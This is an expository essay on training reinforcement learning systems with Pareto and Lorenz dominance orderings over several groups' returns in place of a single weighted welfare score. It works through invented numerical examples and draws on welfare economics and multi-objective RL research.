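# Training AI on dominance orderings instead of a single weighted welfare score

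## Why train an AI on an ordering that leaves some outcomes unranked?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives numerical scores for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise them. Developers use this method to control machines, allocate scarce resources and fine-tune language models. Most of this training relies on a single score. When the program's actions affect several groups of people, designers usually calculate that score by multiplying the effect on each group by a weight and adding the results. The weights determine how much one group must gain to make up for another group's loss, which is a moral question on which people disagree.

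The alternative to a single score is to train on an ordering that ranks one outcome above another only when the first scores higher under every weighting in some set. All other pairs are left unranked. The idea combines work in welfare economics on incomplete rankings, which goes back to about 1970, with newer engineering research on programs that learn from several rewards at once.

### From reward to return vector

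*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) studies, among other applications, a public health programme whose staff can contact only a few beneficiaries at a time. The staff want software to choose whom to contact. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here how engaged each beneficiary is with the programme. An *action* is a choice the software can make in that state, such as contacting one person and not another. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that scores its immediate result. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in every state, and training changes this rule.

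An action also affects which states come later, so choosing the largest immediate reward is often a mistake. Training therefore aims to maximize the *expected return*, the total reward from following a policy over time, averaged over chance events. Many systems also shrink later rewards using a discount factor γ, a number below 1.

With one reward, every policy has one expected return, and any two policies compare as numbers do. But the health programme has more than one plausible reward. As Kim and colleagues point out, one reward function might favour older beneficiaries and another those on low incomes. If each group keeps its own reward, a policy has a *return vector*, a list with one expected return per group. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write it as

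V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where E stands for the average over chance events and each r is a list of rewards, one for every objective. An objective can be an aim, such as safety or low cost. It can also be a person's or group's welfare, and a short review by Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, sets out that case, with one entry for each stakeholder.

### What a weighting decides

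Suppose training could produce three policies for the health programme, with the invented returns below. The last three columns give the weighted sum when older people get a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.6 and low-income people get the remaining weight.

| Policy | Older people | Low-income people | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
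| C | 5 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The facts about the programme are the same in every column, but the policy that successful training produces depends on the weights. At equal weights, it produces policy A. At a weight of 0.3, it produces policy B, which more than doubles the low-income group's return and leaves older people 4 points worse off. The switch happens at a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43.

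Weighted sums are popular partly because they are convenient. Weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up over time gives the same total as adding them up first and then weighting them. The problem can therefore be treated as an ordinary one with a single reward and solved with standard algorithms. This shortcut doesn't work for a non-linear rule, such as "maximise the return of the worse-off group", which Vamplew and colleagues stress has to be applied to the accumulated returns rather than to the reward at each step.

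A weight in the table sets how much an older person's welfare counts relative to a low-income person's. Weights can also give priority to whoever is badly off, whichever group they belong to. To do this, the designer sorts the entries of the return vector from lowest to highest and gives the lower positions more weight, as in fairness research described in the 2024 review. With two thirds of the weight on the worse-off position, A scores about 4.7 and B about 5.3, so B wins although neither group has special status. A plain sum gives the badly off no such priority. The economist Amartya Sen (1999) called utilitarianism "distribution indifferent" because it maximises the total however unequally people share it.

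Kim and colleagues use a family of welfare functions that ranges from the plain average to the minimum, with increasing concern for the worse-off in between. A single parameter sets the position in this range, and they note that a small change in it can sometimes produce a very different policy. In the table, A does best by the average and B does best by the minimum.

Better measurement of the health programme would make the returns in the table more accurate, but it would not tell anyone how to trade 4 points for older people against 3 points for the poor. From the 1930s, Lionel Robbins argued that no empirical test can compare one person's welfare with another's. If he was right, the units in the two columns don't even share a common scale. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites survey evidence that even professional philosophers disagree on a wide range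 of ethical questions, and psychological work in which moral values differ by culture and political party. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) gives environmental policy and pandemic response as areas where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

Current AI research still relies on weighted sums. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own weights over a list of values, but assumes that the agent's outlook is a linear combination of those values, and calls its framework "welfarist utilitarian". *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on a reward based on people's judgements of their answers. That reward is often a blend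 of criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, in proportions that the developer fixes before training. When a model is strongly optimised for this reward, it concentrates on the answers that score best under those proportions. Users who would weigh the criteria differently, and for whom another answer is best, are then worse off.

### The engineers' case against one reward fixed in advance

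Much of the engineering argument took shape in 2021, when Vamplew and colleagues replied to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. Silver and colleagues had proposed that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence, and had written that a single number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues disputed this on technical and ethical grounds. They argued that some good compromises are not the best choice under any weighted sum. If three policies return (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the weights sum to 1, one of the first two always scores at least 5 while the third scores 4, so no weighting selects the third. They also argued that because people disagree about ethics, the designers of an AI system have no agreed standard to copy, so nobody should expect them to specify the reward correctly, "especially not in one go".

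Hayes and colleagues describe how designers in practice arrive at a single reward. For a reservoir that generates power, irrigates farms and must not flood the shore, an engineer assigns a number to each of these, trains a policy, then adjusts the numbers and retrains until the behaviour seems acceptable. Their main objection is that this leaves the trade-offs to the engineer, who is guessing what the government or the farmers want and also how the numbers will affect behaviour, because doubling the reward for power need not double the power. The engineer also tries only a few of the possible weightings, and so may miss a much better policy. They cite a study on engaging a vehicle clutch quickly and smoothly that used a single reward and got acceptable results, and a later one that tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies. They add that a single score is little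 help in explaining an accident, that some preferences do not fit a weighted sum at all, and that the system must be retrained when people change their minds.

These are good reasons for keeping the return vector but weaker reasons for doing without weights, and the engineers mostly do not claim otherwise. They usually train a set of policies, one for each trade-off somebody might want, and let the people responsible choose afterwards. Those people are better placed to decide on the trade-off, whether they set weights or make a choice that has the same effect. Vamplew and colleagues add a cycle of review, in which overseers look at what the chosen policy did and switch to another if they dislike the result.

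### Ranking only what every admissible weighting ranks

Economists arrived at the stronger idea that an incomplete ranking may be enough to act on. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that the literature had considered only two extremes, in which welfare is either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. Everyday judgement falls between them. His example, which he repeated in his Nobel lecture, is Nero and the burning of Rome. Hardly anyone doubts that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, and we can be sure of this without knowing exactly how to convert one Roman's welfare into another's.

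Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explains how Sen formalised this. The social score is a weighted sum whose weights are known only to lie in a given set. In training, that set contains the *admissible weights*, the weightings that nobody involved is prepared to rule out. One return vector ranks above another if its weighted sum is at least as high under every admissible weighting and higher under at least one. If every admissible weighting gives the two vectors equal scores, they rank equally. If some weightings favour one vector and some the other, the two are *incomparable*.

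Suppose the people behind the health programme cannot agree on a weight for older people, but all accept that it lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Because the scores change linearly with the weight, checking the two ends of the range is enough. A and B both score higher than C at both ends, though A's margin at 0.3 is narrow. A scores higher than B at one end and lower at the other, so the ordering leaves that pair unranked. The result is a *partial order*, in which whatever ranks above A also ranks above everything below A, but some pairs are unranked. A and B are the *non-dominated* policies, meaning that no available policy ranks above them.

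A and B are incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good, any small improvement to B would put it ahead. But if we raise both of B's returns by 0.1, A still scores higher at a weight of 0.6, so the pair stays unranked.

The ordering can rank more policies when the set of weightings is smaller. With a single weighting, it is the ordinary weighted sum and ranks everything. The set of all non-negative weightings gives Pareto dominance, which ranks one policy above another only if the first is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. It puts B above C but cannot rank A against C, because C is better for low-income people. The narrower range of weights from 0.3 to 0.6 can rank them. Pivato argues that even such crude comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as paying for disaster relief or quarantining a few people to protect millions. Like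 Sen, he also thinks the variety of values in a society may make some gaps in the ranking inevitable. Miyagishima and Yoshida apply the approach to disagreement about inequality, replacing the set of weights with a set of welfare functions that differ in how strongly they favour the worse-off.

The proposal is to train only on the rankings that all admissible weightings share. In the example, training would push the software away from C but would not favour A over B or B over A. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) already use a version of this in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*. They train software to plan city transport networks, treating the benefits to different groups as separate objectives. They use a dominance rule that favours more even distributions because, they argue, equal weighting also assumes an exact preference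 that the decision-makers may not hold.

### Too little signal, or weights by another route

A dominance ordering may leave too much unranked for a program to learn from it. With a single reward, the learner can compare any two attempts and see which was better and by how much, but an unranked pair gives it no direction. The difficulty ought to grow with the number of groups, since any change is then more likely to hurt at least one of them. The 2024 review reports that most work on learning from several rewards considers only two to four objectives, whereas one standard psychological list of basic human values has ten, and a policy may have far more stakeholders than that. Michailidis and colleagues warn that the number of undominated policies can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

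However, there is some evidence that Pareto dominance can still provide many usable comparisons. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train language models to call software tools, and examine answers that an earlier method discards because they score above the group average on one reward and below it on another. With two rewards, about 88% of these answers still Pareto-dominated at least one other answer to the same prompt or were Pareto-dominated by one; with three rewards, the figure was about 87%. But the rewards were correctness, length and format, which do not conflict in the way that the interests of people competing for a fixed budget do.

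The other doubt is whether a dominance ordering really avoids weights. The health programme can run only one policy at a time. If it runs B, it acts as though older people's weight were at most 3/7, even if nobody has said so. Kim and colleagues make the related complaint that the set of Pareto-undominated policies leaves decision-makers to choose without clear guidance on the trade-offs. The admissible range of weights can also be disputed. If its lower end is reduced from 0.3 to 0.2, A no longer ranks above C, so whoever sets the range decides which policies can be ranked. Weights can also remain in the training objective. Xu and colleagues use a main objective that combines the rewards with equal weights, and add the dominance comparisons as a supplement with a multiplier of 0.1.

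## What do Pareto and Lorenz dominance say, and which weightings do they allow?

Researchers most often propose Pareto dominance and Lorenz dominance for training without agreed weights. Both are defined by comparing return vectors, without using weights. But Pareto dominance, and the kind of Lorenz dominance used in machine learning, each rank one policy above another exactly when every weighting in a certain set agrees. A designer who chooses one of these orderings is therefore still judging which weightings to allow.

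Two groups are too few to show how these orderings differ, so the example from here on has three groups and five new policies, again with invented returns.

| Policy | Returns to groups 1, 2, 3 | Sorted, worst-off first | Running totals | Share of total: worst-off group; worst-off two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 6, 6) | (6, 6, 6) | (6, 12, 18) | 33%; 67% |
| B | (12, 7, 3) | (3, 7, 12) | (3, 10, 22) | 14%; 45% |
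| C | (3, 12, 5) | (3, 5, 12) | (3, 8, 20) | 15%; 40% |
| D | (5, 6, 6) | (5, 6, 6) | (5, 11, 17) | 29%; 65% |
| E | (9, 4, 7) | (4, 7, 9) | (4, 11, 20) | 20%; 55% |

### Pareto dominance

v Pareto dominates v′ if no group does worse under v and at least one does better, that is, if vᵢ ≥ v′ᵢ for every i and vⱼ > v′ⱼ for some j. Among the ten pairs in the table, the only case of dominance is A over D, because A gives group 1 one point more and the other groups the same. In each of the other nine pairs, switching in either direction would leave at least one group worse off. The Pareto front is therefore A, B, C and E.

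The literature uses "weak" dominance in two senses. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses it for an outcome that is at least as good for everyone, ties included. *Representing the Non-dominated Set of Multi-objective Optimization Problems with Polyhedral Ordering Cones* (Weuste and Stiglmayr, 2026) uses it for an outcome that is strictly better on every objective.

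Pareto dominance compares each group's return under one policy with the same group's return under the other, so it cannot rank B and C. Under both policies, one group gets 12 and another gets 3, while the remaining group gets 7 under B and 5 under C. Anyone who does not care which group gets which return would therefore choose B. Siddique and colleagues call this indifference *impartiality*, and economists call it anonymity. Both kinds of Lorenz dominance build it in by sorting the returns before comparing them.

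### Ordinary Lorenz dominance compares shares

Max Otto Lorenz introduced the Lorenz curve in a 1905 article. Kleiber (2005) gives its modern form in *The Lorenz curve in economics and econometrics*. With people ordered from poorest to richest, the curve plots the share of all income that the poorest k of them receive, for every k. One distribution ranks above another by *ordinary Lorenz dominance* if its curve is nowhere lower and somewhere higher.

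With three groups, this means comparing the two shares in the table's last column. A ranks first because every group has a third, followed by D and then E. B and C both rank below E, but neither ranks above the other, because the worst-off group has a slightly larger share under C while the worst-off two together have a larger share under B. The comparison therefore ranks nine of the ten pairs.

Ordinary Lorenz dominance ranks so many pairs because it ignores the total to be shared. If every return in A is halved, the result is (3, 3, 3), and each group still has a third. The ordering therefore treats (3, 3, 3) as equal to A and ranks it above B, even though B Pareto dominates it by giving one group the same 3 and the others 12 and 7.

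This insensitivity is useful for income statistics because, as Kleiber notes, currencies and inflation don't affect the comparison. It looks dangerous for training, because a program that learned from ordinary Lorenz dominance alone could improve its ranking by destroying some of the best-off group's return. *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions* (Bellù and Liberati, 2005), a teaching module for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, starts with five people who have incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. Cutting the top income to 13 counts as an improvement under ordinary Lorenz dominance, though nobody gains. Raising the middle income from 9 to 11 instead makes the two curves cross, so the ordering cannot rank this change as an improvement, even though it helps one person and hurts no one.

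Trannoy and Weymark (2007) point out in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism* that the ordinary Lorenz curve is undefined when the average is zero and lies above the line of equality, instead of below it, when the average is negative. For example, if two groups have returns of −3 and −1, the total is −4 and the worse-off group's "share" is 75%. Its share would be 50% if both groups had −2, so the unequal outcome has the higher curve. Averages can easily be negative in reinforcement learning, where rewards often include penalties.

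### Generalized Lorenz dominance compares amounts

*Generalized Lorenz dominance* keeps the sorting but drops the division by the total. Write v₍₁₎ for the lowest entry of v, v₍₂₎ for the next lowest and so on. The running totals are

L(v) = (v₍₁₎, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎, …, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎ + … + v₍ₙ₎),

and v dominates v′ if L(v) Pareto dominates L(v′). In words, for every k the k worst-off groups together get at least as much, and for some k they get more.

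A still ranks above D because its running totals (6, 12, 18) are all higher than D's (5, 11, 17). B now ranks above C because their worst-off groups tie at 3 and B's other two running totals are higher. E also ranks above C because its first two running totals are higher and both have an overall total of 20. The other seven pairs remain unranked, and A, B and E are undominated.

The first running total is the return of the worst-off group, and the last is the sum over all groups. A policy therefore can't dominate one with a higher minimum or a larger sum. A has the highest minimum and B has the highest sum, so neither dominates the other. The halved version of A has running totals of 3, 6 and 9, so all five policies dominate it.

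Machine-learning papers usually call this ordering just "Lorenz dominance". Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013) do so in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, and Michailidis and colleagues follow them. A reader who knows the term from economics could easily conclude, wrongly, that these systems pursue equality no matter how much it reduces the total. Mathematicians call the ordering weak supermajorization.

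All five policies affect the same three groups. When a policy can change the size of the population, economists usually divide the running totals by the number of people. Trannoy and Weymark warn that this measures welfare per head, so a policy that slightly lowers the average and leaves the shares unchanged counts as a loss, however many people it adds.

### Transfers from the better-off to the worse-off

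The running totals follow from a principle named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. A *Pigou-Dalton transfer* moves an amount smaller than the gap between two groups from the better-off group to the worse-off one. The principle holds that such a transfer improves the outcome. In an example from Perny and colleagues, moving 4 units turns (14, 6) into (10, 10). Moving more than 8 would leave the two groups further apart than they started.

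Papers set different upper limits on the transfer. Aaberge (2003), in *Mean-Spread-Preserving Transformations*, requires both parties to keep their places in the income ranking. Perny and colleagues allow any amount up to the whole gap, which would swap the two parties' returns. The choice of limit makes little difference if it doesn't matter who gets which return. For example, moving 6 units from the party with 14 to the party with 6 gives (8, 12), the same two returns as moving 2 units.

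Two transfers turn C, (3, 12, 5), into E, (9, 4, 7). Group 2 first gives 2 to group 3, which makes (3, 10, 7), and then gives 6 to group 1. The second transfer puts group 1 ahead of group 2 but narrows the gap between them from 7 to 5.

Perny and colleagues cite a theorem that v generalized Lorenz dominates v′ exactly when some sequence of Pareto improvements and Pigou-Dalton transfers leads from v′ to v. The sequence may also include swaps, but it can't consist only of swaps. Generalized Lorenz dominance is therefore the smallest consistent ordering that ranks a vector higher after either a Pareto improvement or a Pigou-Dalton transfer.

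*Extension of Generalized Lorenz Dominance Criterion to Multivariate Attributes* (Nakamura, 2012) gives a short proof that also shows how to build the sequence. The first step adds the difference between the two totals to the best-off entry of the worse vector. The totals are then equal, and transfers can produce the better vector. For D, the addition gives (5, 6, 7), and a transfer of 1 then gives A's (6, 6, 6). For C in sorted form, the addition gives (3, 5, 14), and a transfer of 2 then gives B's (3, 7, 12). In matrix form, the better vector is yP + s, where y is the worse vector, P is a non-negative matrix that averages the entries because its rows and columns each add up to 1, and s is a list of non-negative additions.

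The ordering rests on the judgements that gains without losses are good, that narrowing a gap in welfare without lowering the total is good, and that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. People can object to the second and third judgements even if they have never discussed weights.

The theorem does not cover transfers that reduce total welfare. Moving from E to A raises the worst-off position from 4 to 6 but lowers the other two by a combined 4, so the total drops from 20 to 18. Whether the move is an improvement depends on how much priority the worst-off deserve, and generalized Lorenz dominance leaves E and A unranked.

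### Which weightings have to agree

One policy Pareto-dominates another, in the sense of being at least as good for each named group, exactly when its weighted sum is at least as large under every non-negative weighting of the groups. If the policy is at least as good for each group, every term of its weighted sum is at least as large, and so is the sum. Conversely, the non-negative weightings include those that put all the weight on a single group, so a policy whose sum is at least as large under every weighting must be at least as good for each group.

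To dominate D, A must score at least as high under every weighting and strictly higher under at least one. A rule that required a strictly higher score under every weighting would not rank A above D, because they tie when all the weight is on group 2 or group 3.

For generalized Lorenz dominance, the weights attach to positions. Let w₁ be the weight on the worst-off position, w₂ the weight on the next, and so on, and require w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0, so that the rank weights never favour the better-off. Economists call the weighted sum of sorted returns a generalized Gini welfare function. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, rewrite it as a sum of running totals:

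w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎ = (w₁ − w₂)L₁ + (w₂ − w₃)L₂ + … + wₙLₙ.

The weighted score also equals the sum of the running totals, each multiplied by the drop in weight from its last position to the next. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the drops are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, where the final drop is from the last weight to zero. E scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.9 using the original weights and 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 11 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.9 using the running totals. C scores 5.4 either way.

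The drops are never negative, so a policy whose running totals are all at least as high cannot score lower. Conversely, the set includes the weights (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the scores under these three are the running totals. A policy that scores at least as high under every weighting in the set must therefore have running totals that are all at least as high. Siddique and colleagues use weights that fall strictly from each position to the next, so every narrowing transfer raises the score. Equal weights also belong to the set, but under them transfers leave the score unchanged.

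Generalized Lorenz dominance has a third description, which uses no weights. A designer can apply the same function g to each group's return and add up the results, where g is increasing and concave, meaning that each extra unit adds no more than the one before, as with a square root or a logarithm. One vector generalized Lorenz dominates another exactly when its sum is at least as high for every such g and higher for some. Trannoy and Weymark call this the Kakwani–Shorrocks theorem. They add that the result still holds if the class also includes welfare functions that are not sums, as long as these increase with every return, ignore which group receives which return, and are quasi-concave, which means they never rank a mixture of two outcomes below both.

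Half of the proof follows from the steps described above. A Pareto improvement cannot lower the sum, because g is increasing. A transfer cannot lower it either, because g is concave, so the worse-off group gains at least as much in g as the better-off group loses. For the other half, let g count a group's return only up to a cap t, so that g(x) = min(x, t). The k-th running total is the highest value that

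min(v₁, t) + … + min(vₙ, t) − (n − k)t

reaches as t varies. For E and k = 1, the best cap is 4, and the expression gives 12 − 8 = 4, the first running total. If v has at least as high a capped sum as v′ for every t, it also has at least as high a running total for every k. (Above the cap g is flat and not increasing, but adding a tiny slope fixes this without changing the conclusion.)

Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya proved the result for equal totals, first in 1929 and in full in 1934. *A model of social welfare improving transfers* (Magdalou, 2021) states it as three equivalent conditions: Pigou-Dalton transfers can turn the second distribution into the first, the first has at least as high an average utility under every concave utility function, and the first has a Lorenz curve that is nowhere lower. Tomić extended the result to unequal totals in 1949, and Kolm found a version in 1969. Shorrocks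 (1983) and Kakwani (1984) seem to have been the first to apply the generalized Lorenz curve to populations of different sizes. According to Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), the link to welfare was surprising because economists had seen the Lorenz curve mainly as a description of inequality, not as a basis for value judgements.

### The same ordering but different winners

Rank weights and concave sums produce the same ordering, but they can put different policies first. Among concave sums, square roots put B first and g(x) = −1/x puts A first. The function g(x) = −1/√x, which gives more weight to the worse-off than square roots do but less than −1/x does, puts E first. No set of rank weights puts E alone in first place, because E beats B only if the worst-off position counts more than three times as much as the best-off, and A beats E under any such weights. At most, E is in a three-way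 tie for first, when the weights are in the ratio 3 : 3 : 1.

So a designer who trained one policy for each set of rank weights could miss E, even though nothing in the table dominates it. That is a loss only if the system cannot randomise, because tossing a coin between A and B gives expected returns of (9, 6.5, 4.5), whose running totals of (4.5, 11, 20) dominate E's (4, 11, 20). Do and Usunier prove that when a recommender system may randomise what it shows, every undominated policy is best under some rank weights. They also show that another family of welfare functions, sums of power functions with a single adjustable exponent, cannot in general reach all of these policies.

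### Checking only the corners

Checking finitely many weightings can be enough to show that infinitely many agree. For the health programme, checking the two ends of the range of weights was enough. The same shortcut works whenever a finite list of linear conditions, such as w₁ ≥ w₂, defines the set of weightings. Mathematicians call such a set polyhedral. It has finitely many corners, and every other weighting in it is a mixture of these, apart from a scale factor that affects no comparison. A policy that is at least as good as another at every corner is therefore at least as good throughout the set.

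Weuste and Stiglmayr state the result in matrix form. They put the corner weightings into the rows of a matrix, multiply each outcome by it, and compare the products by Pareto dominance. The undominated outcomes are the same as under the original ordering, provided there are enough different corners that no two outcomes give the same product. In one of their examples, each part of a solution has a grade, such as good, fair or bad, instead of a number. Counting the parts with the worst grade, then those with either of the two worst grades, and so on, turns this into a Pareto problem.

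Generalized Lorenz dominance works the same way once the returns are sorted. Its corners are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and weighting the sorted returns by each corner gives their running totals. A method that finds Pareto-undominated vectors can therefore also find Lorenz-undominated ones if it works on the running totals of accumulated returns.

### Smaller sets rank more pairs

In *Representative endowments and uniform Gini orderings of multi-attribute welfare*, Mosler (2021) chooses a set of rank weightings and ranks one distribution above another when no weighting in the set scores it lower and at least one scores it higher. The largest set contains all non-negative weightings, including those that favour the better-off. This gives dominance between sorted vectors, compared entry by entry. B (3, 7, 12) ranks above C (3, 5, 12), but E (4, 7, 9) does not, because C's best-off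 group gets more. If the set contains only weightings that never favour the better-off, E also ranks above C.

Suppose everyone also accepts that no position should count more than three times as much as another. The corners are now (1, 1, 1), (3, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 1). B scores 22, 28 and 42 at these corners and E scores 20, 28 and 42, so B ranks above E. Both now also rank above D. Six pairs have a ranking, and only A and B are undominated. If the limit falls from three times to twice, B scores 22, 25 and 32 against A's 18, 24 and 30, so B ranks above A and all the others. B ranks above A at any limit up to 7/3, and at higher limits neither ranks above the other.

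A different restriction has the opposite effect. Aaberge studies how to rank Lorenz curves that cross, and one class of inequality measures considered there gives more weight to transfers lower down the distribution. A simple version for three groups requires the weight to drop at least as much from the worst-off position to the middle as from the middle to the best-off. The second drop must also be at least as large as the best-off position's weight. The corner weightings are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). E scores 4, 15 and 35 at these, while B scores 3, 13 and 35, so E ranks above B. A scores 6, 18 and 36 and ranks above all the other options.

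The table adds one more restriction, which Mosler also discusses: only the poorer part of the population counts.

| Weightings that have to agree | Pairs ranked, out of 10 | Undominated policies |
|---|---|---|
| All non-negative weightings of named groups (Pareto) | 1 | A, B, C, E |
| All non-negative rank weights | 2 | A, B, E |
| Rank weights that never favour the better-off (generalized Lorenz) | 3 | A, B, E |
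| The same, with no position over three times another | 6 | A, B |
| The same as generalized Lorenz, with drops that never grow towards the top | 8 | A |
| The same as generalized Lorenz, with no weight on the best-off | 10 | A |

Removing weightings from a set never reverses a ranking, though it can turn one into a tie. But two smaller sets taken from the same larger one can produce conflicting rankings, as they do here for B and E, so an ordering that ranks more pairs is not necessarily better. Each smaller set's extra rankings come from a view about how much the worst-off position may count, and people who accept generalized Lorenz dominance could reasonably hold either view.

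Designers can also restrict the weights on specific objectives to a range, as the health programme did for older people. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) describes a panel that ranks students by average mark and credits earned, and can restrict the weight on the average mark to between 70% and 80%.

Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, ask for even less. The decision-maker states a preference between a few pairs of outcomes, and the method infers others by assuming that a preference still holds when both outcomes are scaled by the same factor or have the same amount added to them. Each stated preference removes the weightings that contradict it. In one of their examples, a prospector deciding whether to test for oil and whether to drill has four Pareto-undominated plans:

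- test, then drill unless the result is bad (payoff 22.5, environmental damage 17.56)
- drill without testing (20 and 14.2)
- test, then drill only if the result is very good (11 and 12.78)
- do nothing (0 and 0)

Suppose the prospector judges that one more unit of payoff is not worth one more unit of damage. This rules out the first plan, which gains 2.5 in payoff over drilling untested but causes 3.36 more damage. It also rules out the third plan, which gains 11 in payoff over doing nothing but causes 12.78 in damage. Two plans remain, and the prospector has not had to choose an exact weight.

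### A dial between sorted vectors and running totals

Michailidis and colleagues let planners set how strongly the ordering favours equal outcomes, using a number λ between 0 and 1. Write σ(v) for the vector sorted from the lowest entry up. Then v *λ-Lorenz dominates* v′ if

λσ(v) + (1 − λ)L(v) Pareto dominates λσ(v′) + (1 − λ)L(v′).

This is generalized Lorenz dominance at λ = 0, and at λ = 1 it compares the sorted vectors component by component. In their example, neither (4, 2) nor (1, 3) Pareto dominates the other, but after sorting, (2, 4) beats (1, 3) in both components. They prove that the undominated set never shrinks as λ rises and always lies inside the Pareto front.

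They describe λ as moving between Lorenz and Pareto dominance, but even λ = 1 is stricter than Pareto because it ignores which person gets which level of welfare. In the five-policy example, λ = 1 removes C, which is on the Pareto front. The undominated policies in that example are A, B and E at every value of λ.

It does affect the two-group vectors (5, 8) and (3, 9). The combined vectors are (5, 13 − 5λ) and (3, 12 − 3λ), so (5, 8) dominates when λ is at most 0.5, and the pair is unranked when λ is higher.

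With two groups, a little algebra shows that the choice of λ in Michailidis and colleagues' criterion determines which rank weights are allowed, although they stress that the criterion puts no weights on the objectives. One option dominates another only if it does at least as well under all rank weights in which the worse-off position counts at least 1 − λ times as much as the better-off one. At λ = 0.5, for instance, the worse-off position must count at least half as much.

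An odd consequence is that, for any λ above 0, the ordering favours a transfer only if it also increases the total. The same paper illustrates fairness by moving 3 units from the better-off entry of (8, 0) to the other, giving (5, 3). This is an improvement when λ = 0, but with λ = 0.1 the combined vectors are (3, 7.7) after the transfer and (0, 8) before it, so neither ranks above the other. With two groups, the worse-off group's gain, multiplied by 1 − λ, must at least equal the better-off group's loss. A planner who raises λ even slightly above 0 to relax the fairness requirement therefore gives up the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which a transfer from better-off to worse-off is an improvement even if the total stays the same.

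## How many comparisons does a dominance ordering settle?

A dominance ordering gives a learner no direction on the pairs it leaves unranked, so the share of pairs it ranks is a rough measure of its training signal. We can calculate this share for random outcomes and use it as a baseline for judging real data and real training.

### Pareto dominance between random outcomes

Suppose two outcomes each give returns to d groups, and all the returns are independent random numbers. Each group's two returns come from the same continuous distribution, so ties never occur. The first outcome is then better for any one group with probability 1/2, and better for all d groups with probability (1/2)^d. The same is true of the second outcome. The chance that one of them Pareto dominates the other is therefore

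2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d).

This is one half for two groups and one quarter for three. It is 1 in 512, or about 0.2%, for ten, which is the number of basic values in the psychological list mentioned earlier.

Learners often compare a whole batch of attempts, which helps because each attempt can be paired with many others. A batch of 16 contains 120 pairs. With three groups, Pareto dominance ranks 30 of them on average, but with ten groups it ranks about one pair in every four batches. Xu and colleagues found that about 88% of language-model answers could be ranked against at least one other answer, but the share of pairs that could be ranked may be much lower.

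Evolutionary algorithms have the same difficulty. They build each new generation of candidate solutions from the better ones in the last, and many use Pareto dominance to decide which those are. Among 100 random candidates with two objectives, only about 5 are undominated on average. If we rank the candidates from best to worst on the first objective, the k-th is undominated only if it beats all those above it on the second, which has probability 1/k, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 is about 5.2. With ten objectives, each of the other 99 candidates dominates a given one with probability 1/1,024. The chance that any of them does is at most 99/1,024, so on average at least 90 of the 100 are undominated.

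Researchers call this a loss of selection pressure. When nearly every candidate is undominated, the algorithm chooses parents mostly by its tie-breaking rule, which often favours candidates that are unlike the rest, regardless of quality. The 90 candidates in this example are random and may be far from the Pareto front, so being undominated within a batch is very weak evidence of quality.

### Sorting the returns first

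Orderings that ignore which group gets which return can rank far more pairs. One such ordering sorts each outcome's returns and compares them position by position. If all 2d returns are listed together from highest to lowest, the first outcome ranks above the second exactly when, at every point in the list, at least as many of the returns so far belong to the first as to the second. When every group's return comes from the same distribution, finding the probability of this is the classic ballot problem, and the answer is 1/(d + 1). Either outcome can rank higher, so the comparison ranks 2/(d + 1) of all pairs. With ten groups that is 18%, more than 90 times the share under Pareto dominance.

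Generalized Lorenz dominance ranks every pair that comparing sorted returns ranks, and some others, so it ranks at least 2/(d + 1) of pairs. The exact share depends on the distribution of returns. For two groups whose returns are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, integration gives 5/6, compared with 2/3 for sorted returns and 1/2 for Pareto dominance.

The share still tends to zero as the number of groups grows. *Entangled States Are Typically Incomparable* (Jain, Kwan and Michelen, 2024) proved this for *majorization*, the same comparison between vectors with equal totals. The question came from quantum physics, where majorization determines whether two people in separate laboratories can convert one shared entangled state into another. The proof confirmed Michael Nielsen's 1999 conjecture that they almost never can when the states are random and the systems are large.

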